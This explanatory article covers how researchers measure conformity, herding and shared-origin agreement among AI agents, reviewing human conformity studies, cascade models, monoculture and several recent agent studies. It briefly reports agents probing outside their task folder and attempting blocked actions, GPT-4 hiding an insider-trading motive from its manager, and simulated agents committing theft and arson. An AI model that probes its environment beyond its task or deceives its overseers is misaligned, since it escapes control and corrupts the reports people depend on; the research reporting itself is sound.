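# Measuring conformity in populations of AI agents: how to tell whether agents are converging on shared behaviour

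## What it means for AI agents to act alike

Conformity, in a population of AI agents, is a change in an agent's behaviour toward that of other agents, caused by exposure to what they do or say. Large numbers of agents now work side by side and often give the same answer or take the same action, but conformity is only one possible cause. The cause matters to anyone who relies on the result, because agreement among eighty agents strongly supports a conclusion if each agent reached it from separate evidence, but adds almost nothing to the first agent's evidence if the others copied it.

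An agent here is an AI model that takes actions toward a task, with its own instructions, tools and memory. The model is a very large file of numbers, which a company sets by training. Training is expensive, but running another copy only requires a machine that can load the file. So a business that wants fifty agents to answer its customers starts one model fifty times and gives each copy its own customer and notes. A "researcher", a "critic" and a "manager" on the same team may well be the same model with three different sets of instructions.

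Copies of the same model can behave differently because their instructions and memories differ. Most systems also pick each word partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question.

### The vocabulary

*Agreement* is the share of cases in which two or more agents give the same answer or take the same action, whatever the reason. If two coding agents read the same hundred bug reports and choose the same repair for 70 of them, their agreement is 70%. *Convergence* is a rise in agreement over time, again whatever the reason. The same two agents converged if they matched on 50 reports in spring and 70 in autumn.

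*Conformity* means that an agent changes its behaviour because of what other agents do. For example, an agent reviewing a contract passes a clause as harmless when it works alone, but marks the clause as risky after reading that three other reviewers did so. *Herding* is conformity at the level of a population, where earlier choices lead later agents to choose the same thing. Purchasing agents are herding if they can see a running tally of suppliers and drift toward whichever supplier is ahead. A *cascade* is herding that reinforces itself, so that early choices largely decide the outcome. For example, the first two purchasing agents happen to pick one supplier and the next ninety-eight follow, though most of them hold quotes that favour its rival.

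Some shared behaviour is useful because it is shared. A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways of coordinating, which agents follow because others do. Agents that share code might all write dates with the year first. Putting the day first would have worked as well, but mixing the two would cause errors. A *norm* is a rule that agents follow only if enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Agents that share a pool of computers might each release a machine as soon as a job ends, but stop doing so once too many others hoard machines.

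A *monoculture* is a population whose members depend on the same component, so they tend to fail together. Suppose ten thousand shops run their customer-service agents on one model. A message that tricks one agent into paying a fraudulent refund will probably trick the rest, even though no agent has observed another.

### Four reasons for one result

Suppose 100 agents each recommend one of two software libraries, X or Y, and 80 choose X. There are four broad reasons why those 80 might have made the same choice.

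- The evidence points one way. X is the better library, and the tests that each agent ran for itself show it.
- The agents share a model, and that model leans toward X, perhaps because X filled more of its training text.
- They share instructions or inputs. The company's standard prompt has a line in praise of X, or every agent read the same web page.
- They followed one another. A few early agents posted "X" to a shared channel and later ones took it up.

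The count of 80 fits all of these equally well. A researcher can run the task again with the same agents, prompts and documents, but hide each agent's output from the others. The agents' behaviour in this condition is their *independent baseline*.

When the agents choose in isolation, about 80 still choose X if the original agreement came from good test results, a bias shared by every copy of the model, or a line in the prompt, because isolation removes none of these causes. It removes only the agreement that came from agents following one another. If agents left to themselves split evenly between the libraries, the count drops to about 50.

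If 100 agents each pick X independently with a probability of 80%, the number picking X will be between 72 and 88 in roughly nineteen runs out of twenty. A fall from 80 to 75 in a single rerun is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

In real populations, agents will usually act alike for several of these reasons at once. If isolating the agents lowers the count from 80 to 65, then agents following one another accounts for roughly 15 of the original 80. Evidence, model and instructions together account for the other 65, but this experiment cannot show how much each contributes. That takes further experiments that change the model, the prompt or the evidence one at a time.

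### How much agreement chance produces

Even agents with nothing in common agree quite often, simply because competent agents tend to be right. Take two agents facing questions with two possible answers. One is right with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and whether one errs has no bearing on whether the other does. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

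If two agents answer two-choice questions independently and each is right 80% of the time, we expect them to agree on 68% of the questions (64% where both are right plus 4% where both are wrong). At 95% accuracy, the expected agreement is 90.5%, and if both agents answer by flipping a coin, it is 50%.

This formula is a simple *null model*, a statistical account of how much agreement to expect if agents decided independently. *Excess agreement* is observed agreement minus what the chosen null model predicts. If the two 80%-accurate agents agree on 85% of questions, their excess agreement is 17 percentage points.

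Of the 100 agents, 80 choose X and 20 choose Y, so a pair drawn at random agrees 67.7% of the time. Independent agents with 80% accuracy would agree 68% of the time. If X is the right answer and the agents are about that accurate, they agree no more than independence predicts.

With more than two possible answers, the formula's second term shrinks because two wrong agents may give different wrong answers. Some questions are also harder than others for every agent, which raises agreement even without contact between them. Excess agreement does not amount to conformity, because two copies of one model that share a blind spot will show a lot of it even if they never interact.

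### Asch and the lone dissenter

Psychologists have long compared how people behave in groups with how they behave alone. Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments of this kind, and researchers have since adapted his design to language models.

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated one student in a group of seven to nine and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were all working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The 123 students erred on 36.8% of those rounds. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, erred on 0.7%. This second group is an independent baseline, and the difference of about 36 percentage points is the measure of conformity.

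The size of the majority made little difference beyond three people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a variation in which subjects made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities, up to fifteen, added little. The figure of "about 32%" often cited from Asch matches the result for a majority of three, not the main series. Unanimity mattered a great deal, since one partner who told the truth cut the errors to a quarter.

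Individual students also varied widely around the average. Of the 123 students, 29 never gave in and 6 gave in every time, so about 75% yielded at least once and about 95% held out at least once. According to The Psychologist, sixteen textbooks in one survey mentioned the first percentage and none mentioned the second.

Human conformity rates depend on the task, the population and the incentives. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, still found a rate of 33% among students in Bern, but only 25% when they paid for correct answers. There is no obvious reason why conformity rates among AI agents should be different.

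### Two kinds of influence

Asch's students might have yielded because they doubted their eyes or because they disliked standing out. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two motives, and researchers still use their terms. *Informational* influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, while *normative* influence leads them to conform with what others expect.

To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), ran Asch's task twice with each student, which gave 24 rounds with a wrong majority. Students who sat face to face with the majority made 7.08 errors on average, while students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. Hiding students from one another weakened the normative influence, as expected, but most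 of the errors remained. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat the judgements of others as information even when nobody is watching. When they kept the partitions but told the students that they formed a team, average errors rose to 12.47, even though they had offered theatre tickets to the most accurate teams.

The idea of informational influence applies fairly easily to AI agents, since an agent can treat another agent's answer as evidence. It is much less clear whether anything in a model corresponds to the wish for approval.

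### When ignoring one's own evidence is rational

Informational influence can mislead a whole population even if every member reasons perfectly. Economists showed how in 1992, in two models developed independently.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 diners choosing in turn between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing the odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. Each diner also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B, but the one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can infer the first one's tip. It cancels her own, which leaves the 51-to-49 odds, so she goes to A as well. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All 100 eat at A, even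 though their pooled tips would have shown that B was almost certainly better.

The other model has no initial tilt. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability p, which is more than one half, and sees what earlier people did but not their signals. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

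Ann has only her own signal and follows it. Bob can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal matches hers, he makes the same choice; if it conflicts, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt and Carol's signal is unfavourable. Her signal cancels Ann's, which leaves Bob's adoption. He might have adopted on a coin toss, but more probably his signal was favourable. If each signal is right with probability p, the odds that adopting is right are (1 + p) to (2 − p). When p is 80%, the odds are 1.8 to 1.2, or a 60% chance, so Carol should adopt despite her own signal.

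In general, a cascade begins as soon as one option leads by two choices. From then on, everyone does best to ignore what they privately know, so no new information reaches the group, however many more people choose.

Cascades start early and often go wrong. If each signal is right with probability p = 0.8, there is an 84% chance that a cascade has started by Carol's turn. The chance that the group settles on the right option is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], or about 86%, so roughly one group in seven settles on the wrong one. A person deciding alone would be right 80% of the time. Watching others therefore raises accuracy by only about six points, whereas a large group whose members could see one another's signals would almost always be right.

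Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little information. One new piece of public evidence, no more informative than a single private signal, can break one. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted this with uniformity that rests on penalties, a preference for conforming, or the payoff from matching others, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. That kind of uniformity becomes harder to change the longer it lasts. A cascade and a convention can therefore look the same from outside but respond very differently to a small shock.

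These models make two assumptions that may not hold for AI agents. The first is that each person sees only the others' choices. An agent that reads only its predecessors' final answers is in Carol's position, but one that can also read the test results behind those answers is much better informed. The second is that the private signals are independent. Copies of one model reading the same document may in effect share a single signal, in which case two matching choices at the head of the line carry less information than Carol assumes.

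## How a cohort of agents is defined and recorded

Every figure for agreement is an average over a set of agents, and a different set can give a very different figure. Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each choose between libraries X and Y. Sixty run on model A and choose X 90% of the time. Forty run on model B and choose X 10% of the time. On average, 54 of the first group and 4 of the second choose X, so the share across all 100 agents is 58%.

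Two agents on the same model, whether A or B, agree 82% of the time, while a pair with one agent from each model agrees only 18% of the time. The pooled figures hide this split. Two agents drawn at random agree 51% of the time, about as often as two coin flips, so the population seems to have hardly any preference. Excess agreement doesn't show the split either. Independent agents that each choose X with a probability of 58%, the pooled share, would also agree about 51% of the time, so the excess over a null model built on that share is roughly zero.

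Pooling can also produce convergence when no agent has changed its behaviour. If the company moves 20 agents from model B to model A, the pooled share rises to 74% and the chance that a random pair agrees rises to 61%. This increase in agreement is real, but it comes from the company's choice of models, since agents on each model choose exactly as before.

Researchers who make a claim about convergence have to specify the *population*, meaning all the agents the claim is about, and how they divide it into *cohorts*. A cohort is a set of agents that share a stated trait, which researchers follow or compare as a group.

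### Traits that can define a cohort

The model is the obvious trait to record first, but its name is not enough. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of AI trading agents, that companies that host models update them without notice. Two agents that call the "same" model a month apart may therefore be running different versions. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) compared agents that talked to one another with agents that did not. For one of their six models, from DeepSeek, the two conditions ran under different model identifiers, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. Any difference between those two conditions could come from the conversation or from the version.

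The developer is a broader trait, useful if a company's models resemble one another. The operator (the person or business that runs the agents) matters because its agents often share a prompt and documents. Start date matters because older agents may have begun on an earlier version and have had longer to build up memories. Contact with other agents must also be a trait, since conformity cannot happen without it.

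Instructions, tools and memory make up the rest of an agent's configuration, and they are harder to see from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the origin, capabilities and safety features of 30 widely used agent products. A catalogue like that records the traits that come with a product, but two customers of the same product can give their agents different instructions.

The agents in a cohort can differ greatly. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, for one week. One agent kept the default settings. Four had a different personality file, a text describing the agent's values and tone. Four had a different model, and four had different rules on how freely to act and whether to keep memories. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions.

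| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 8 | 8 |

The agents with different personality files all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their post lengths varied far more than those of the agents on different models. A cohort defined by model alone can therefore contain very different agents. Wilson and colleagues also found that "no configuration layer dominates universally", since the rules and memory settings produced the widest range in communities joined.

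The size of these ranges depends on which settings the researchers picked. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely, and a milder personality file would have narrowed the range. The researchers also ran only one agent per configuration. The agent with strict rules and no memory joined eleven communities, while the one with strict rules and full memory joined four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that memory makes agents settle into habits, but with only one agent of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

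### When many processes are one agent

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one member of a cohort. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies take on separate jobs, and some consult agents built on other companies' models. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. The paper, which is about legal liability, distinguishes two ways of identifying agents. *Thin* identity ties each action to the human behind it. *Thick* identity separates agents by their goals, so copies pursuing one goal together count as one agent.

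Thin identity amounts to defining a cohort by its operator. Thick identity is awkward for measuring conformity, because researchers would need to know the agents' goals before they could count the agents, and the main evidence that agents share a goal is that they behave similarly.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) propose a more practical rule as part of a theory of how misaligned agents might multiply. Their unit is one active AI system with a specified configuration, which covers its model, tools, resource budget and way of recording memory and activity. Machines, processes and individual calls to a model do not count as units. A controller and subagents that work as a single system count as one unit. They also hold the mix of configurations fixed as the population grows, which rules out the false convergence that came from moving agents between models.

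Counting processes instead of systems can reverse a result. Suppose a cohort contains nine agents that work alone, three of which choose X, and one controller with seventeen subagents, all eighteen of which choose X. Counting every process gives 21 out of 27 for X, or 78%. Counting each lone agent as one system, and the controller and its subagents as another, gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. The system count is the better guide to what agents in general choose. In a study of whether subagents defer to their controller, though, that one system is the whole population, and each of its eighteen members counts as an agent.

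Agents are also hard to follow over time. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, notes that agents may keep no memory from one session to the next. Unless someone supplies a lasting record, little connects an agent in one session with the same agent in a later one.

### Following agents as epidemiologists follow people

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave each agent a notebook that carried its notes from task to task. The two public health researchers modelled their design on the Nurses' Health Study, which enrolled American nurses in 1976, regularly asked them about habits such as smoking, and recorded who later had a stroke.

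In their version, the agent takes the place of the nurse. Its model is its "genetic makeup", which is fixed at entry and may be shared by many agents. Its age is the number of tasks it has completed, because models run at different speeds and one agent may do far more work in an hour than another. The researchers enrolled agents on nine models from five developers, roughly in proportion to each developer's share of real use. They estimated those shares from a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures and from rankings by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Cohort averages depend on these estimates, just as the pooled share for library X depended on how many agents ran on each model.

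All agents did the same data-analysis tasks in the same order and were not told to show the behaviours under study. Jiang and Colditz argue that an agent told to be curious demonstrates obedience, so a study can measure curiosity only when it arises unprompted.

The first cohort had 200 agents, each with 18 tasks. The researchers told every agent which files it needed and that the other files were not part of the task. An agent was *curious* if it opened one of those other files anyway. It was *probing* if it went beyond its task folder, for instance by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. Agents were curious in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing later in that task were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). An odds ratio of 1.96 would raise a 20%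 chance to 33%. The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no association.

In the second cohort, 106 agents each worked through 20 tasks. The behaviour of interest was checking, which meant looking at the data before deciding how to analyse it. Agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 30% of tasks. Each standard deviation increase in how often an agent had checked in earlier tasks was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a wrong or missing answer in the next task (0.67 to 0.98). That would lower a 30% chance of failure to about 26%.

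Both cohorts changed as they worked. Agents were curious in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Checking fell from 83% of tasks in the first half to 68% in the second. Someone comparing new agents with experienced ones could mistake such changes for differences between models.

When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If every answer had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, this figure would be 42%, so agents on the same model succeed and fail together much more often than independence predicts. Some of that must come from tasks that are easy or hard for every agent. Measuring how often pairs on different models get different results on the same task would show how much.

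### What a cohort can show about cause

Jiang and Colditz count curiosity only if it came before the probing, which establishes the order of events. They also adjust for model and task when comparing agents, so the result does not simply reflect one model that is both curious and prone to probing.

Observing a cohort cannot rule out a cause that nobody measured. An agent may write "look around before starting" in its notebook after an early task, and that note could lead it both to open spare files (curiosity) and later to search the rest of the machine (probing). Curiosity would then predict probing without causing it, and locking the spare files would not reduce probing. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could avoid about a quarter of probing (5% to 38%), but only if the link is causal. An experiment that removed the spare files for a random half of the agents would test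 whether it is.

In a study of conformity, the exposure is what other agents did, whereas Jiang and Colditz scored agents one by one and defined each exposure as something the agent itself had done. Researchers studying conformity would have to record which outputs of other agents each agent saw, and when, and compare its behaviour with that of matched agents that saw none.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why the matching has to be careful. They asked a group of eight copies of one model to divide a budget. The copies differed only in a private brief, which came in two versions. In one condition, copies with the same brief talked in pairs for 30 rounds. In another, the copies had their briefs but did not talk. Every copy took a short personality test, unrelated to the budget, before and after. In the first of two scenarios, scores summed over five traits moved by 1.68 points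 with conversation and 0.76 without. In the second, they moved by 1.63 points with conversation and 0.71 without.

The researchers then added agents that wrote about as much as the talkers but had no partner. These agents' scores moved by 1.45 and 1.43 points. About three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation therefore occurred without any conversation, and the remaining difference could have been chance. Drift in an agent that is writing to itself is not conformity, so an independent baseline has to give isolated agents as much work as the others. What the agents wrote about the budget was better evidence of mutual influence, because their wording grew more alike within groups that talked but not among the solitary writers.

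Contact also changes how much evidence each agent provides. If the results of n agents in a group have an average correlation of ρ, treating them as independent overstates the sample by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Zheng and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.129 at most, which gives a factor of about 1.9 for eight agents. The *effective number of agents*, meaning the number of independent agents that would provide as much information, was therefore about four. In their other conditions, the correlation was lower and sometimes slightly negative. They recommend treating each interacting group as a single observation, so a study of conformity needs many separate groups as well as many agents.

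### Single-model and mixed worlds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Emergence AI, compared five simulated towns of ten agents each over 15 days. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four of them each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
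|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No thefts, assaults or arson; 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Violence and arson throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few violations, and no votes cast |
| Mixed | 3 | Violations rose fast, then levelled off |

Agents running on the same model also behaved differently when they shared a town with agents running on other models. Thefts, assaults and arson made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents and rose from zero to 0.04% for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift* and suggest that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

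That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. Two of the three Gemini agents committed a total of 216 violations and the third committed 3, so the model's average describes none of them well. The Grok town also had ten roles and lasted four days, while the Grok agents in the mixed town filled three roles and had up to 15 days. Jiang and Colditz's rule of comparing agents after equal amounts of work would remove the difference in running time.

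Replication is the larger problem. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and found the same broad outcome, though the numbers varied. They published figures from one representative run per town and did not report how many runs they did or how much the results varied between them. They therefore say the results do not support ranking the models or drawing conclusions about cause. Readers cannot tell whether a drop from 4.6% to 0.4% is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same town. By contrast, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 independent runs of one simulated forum, identical except for the random seed, and gives confidence intervals.

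The 98% approval rate in the Claude town could come from the shared model or from agents following one another, since none of the five towns had an independent baseline.

### What operators would have to log

Outside the laboratory, researchers would have to reconstruct cohorts from whatever operators happened to keep. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs to understand a trading agent's decisions, and several of them would serve this purpose. Adapted to the study of conformity, the minimum would be:

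- the exact model version, instructions, tools and settings behind each action;
- the operator, the agent's start date and the number of tasks it has completed;
- every change to its memory, with the time;
- every input with its time and source, marked if it came from another agent;
- a link from each subagent to the controller that gave it the task.

Ren and colleagues do not list the second item. A firm has this information about its own agents, but someone who combines the records of several firms does not. The fourth item covers more than message logs, because agents can follow one another through a public tally or a price without exchanging messages.

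An agent's own explanation cannot replace these records. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. They rank stated reasons as the weakest kind of evidence, so an agent's claim that it reached a view alone would not settle whether it had followed others.

With a record of an agent's complete inputs, an investigator could rerun a past decision without the other agents' outputs to build an independent baseline. The investigator would have to run the decision many times both with and without those outputs and compare how often the agent makes each choice, because leading models repeated their own decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time in tests that the survey cites.

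Ren and colleagues checked whether the studies they reviewed recorded five basic elements: time-stamped inputs, stated reasoning, the intent behind each order, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the coding provisional.

The records would also have to cover several operators, because one firm's logs cannot show whether agents across a market are herding. Ren and colleagues found no supervisory text that prescribes a common format for agent records. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading. American rules for brokers protect the firm's books but do not specify whether an agent's prompts and memory changes belong in them. An operator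 could therefore comply with these rules and still delete the evidence needed to study convergence over several years.

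## The view that agents act alike because they are built alike

Agents can make the same choices, and the same mistakes, without interacting. Copies of one model have the same weights. Models from rival companies were trained on much of the same web text and then went through similar further training. Researchers who attribute agreement to these similarities expect agents run separately, as an independent baseline, to behave much like agents in a group.

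### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

The best-known argument about shared origins concerns hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates, and the firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that its rival can also use. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

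Suppose the candidates from best to worst are A, B and C, and the algorithm wrongly ranks C above B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. A firm that relied on its own staff might have noticed that B was better than C.

One such case proves little, since staff make mistakes too. The general argument takes four steps.

1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. If the firm that hires first has used it, the other firm does better with its own staff. The algorithm's top candidate is gone, so a second firm using the algorithm always gets its second choice, while the staff's first choice may still be available.
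2. Improve the algorithm gradually. Once it is nearly perfect, a firm wants it even if its rival has it too. Somewhere in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well either way.
3. At that point, both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm. A firm using its own staff gains when its rival also relies on staff, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind.
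4. Improve the algorithm very slightly again. Each firm now prefers it whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both are still worse off than if they had kept to their staff.

The argument requires two conditions. When two independent rankings put different people first, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. A firm hiring second must also do better, on average, when the rival that hires first has a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

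The loss is small in the worked examples. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another example, with two firms and three candidates, gives a loss of about 4%. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, and an algorithm far better than the staff leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. The original result matters because the harm can arise when each firm simply picks the more accurate tool, without any contact between the firms or any unusual event.

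Identical agents can also do badly when they interact. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study games in which two agents do best by acting differently, as when one car should go and the other should wait. Agents that start with identical parameters and learn in the same way stay identical, so neither settles into going or waiting. They end up choosing at random and sometimes make the same choice.

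### Failing the same people

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the cost to firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at the applicant whom every firm turns down. They use the term *outcome homogenization* for the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every system they deal with, and measure it with a ratio:

homogenization = (share of people whom all the systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

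where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. If three systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and err independently, all three reject 0.1%. If they in fact all reject 2%, the ratio is 20. A value of 1 means no more shared failure than the separate error rates imply.

Bommasani and colleagues expected this ratio to rise when systems share components, and shared training data mostly had that effect. They trained models for separate tasks, such as predicting from census records whether someone has a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. In credit data, the models' error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference.

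Building systems on the same model does not guarantee that they will fail alike. Image classifiers built on CLIP, a large model already trained on images and captions, shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of one photo collection. The way developers adapted CLIP also mattered, as classifiers that used it unchanged shared more failures than those for which it was retrained.

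Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why it can be hard to stop models trained on the same data from making the same errors. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and training several models with fresh randomness can keep them from all making the same one. Other errors come from gaps in the data, which retraining cannot fill. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on it may fail the group. Cutting that chance to 1% takes a dataset of about 4,600 people.

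In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the hiring problem with real language models. Twenty models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

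In a version of the simulation where each firm had one vacancy, a single shared model benefited the applicants who found work. They came closest to getting their preferred employer when all firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant had several offers to choose from. Firms made their worst hires with a single shared model and their best with the latest models from different companies, even though those models resembled one another more than a random selection did.

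### Counting shared mistakes

A measure of shared origin has to exclude agreement that occurs because both agents are right. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer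 on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the two models had no publicly stated connection.

The random baseline treats all wrong options as equally tempting. A well-written test includes wrong answers that look right, so some of the matching would occur between any two test-takers.

The other approach keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy explains. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

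k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement comes from the null model for independent agents. For the two 80%-accurate agents that agreed on 85% of questions instead of the expected 68%, k is 0.17/0.32, or 0.53, so their excess agreement is just over half the maximum possible.

With more than two options, this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues therefore replace both terms. For observed agreement, they take the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with m options, their expected agreement is

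p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If both averages are 80% and there are four options, expected agreement is 65.3%. An observed figure of 75% would give a score of 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

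It might seem that a developer could avoid shared mistakes by pairing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this can disappoint. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one of their tests, which used classifiers that read a model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Those pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. This can happen because shared error depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. Under the formula, if two models each err 10% of the time, the same drop in correlation lowers shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while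 the correlation stays at 0.36 would lower it to 2.0%. Measuring correlation alone can therefore make a mixed team look safer than it is.

### Agreement where no answer is right

All these measures need a correct answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used prompts that have no correct answer, such as "Name a tree." In the larger of two rounds, 105 models each gave one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times per prompt, in separate conversations. When asked to name a tree, they said oak 95% of the time. Parikh calls such agreement "conformity", but the census doesn't show that models influence one another, because no model saw another's answers.

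Even models that avoided the favourite mostly picked the same alternative. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. In the first round, 44 models instructed to pick any word picked "serendipity" 41% of the time. When Parikh asked those 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. Across 20 categories that psychologists have also put to people, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's first responses. When asked for trees, 31% of people said oak first. The comparison is rough, because the people were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. Unlike the models, the students also shared a home country, and 66% of them named the United States when asked for a country. The models named it in 2 of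 820 answers.

Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are compared with the other models' answers. An answer that makes up a share s of the other models' answers scores about −log₂(s) bits, so one that makes up half of them scores about 1 bit and one that makes up 1 in 32 scores about 5. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Related models also shared particular rare answers more often than chance would predict, as they should if models built alike act alike.

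These results fit the view well, since neither contact between the agents nor a correct answer can explain them. A shared preference for oak is harmless, and it matters only if the same tendency carries over to choices with consequences.

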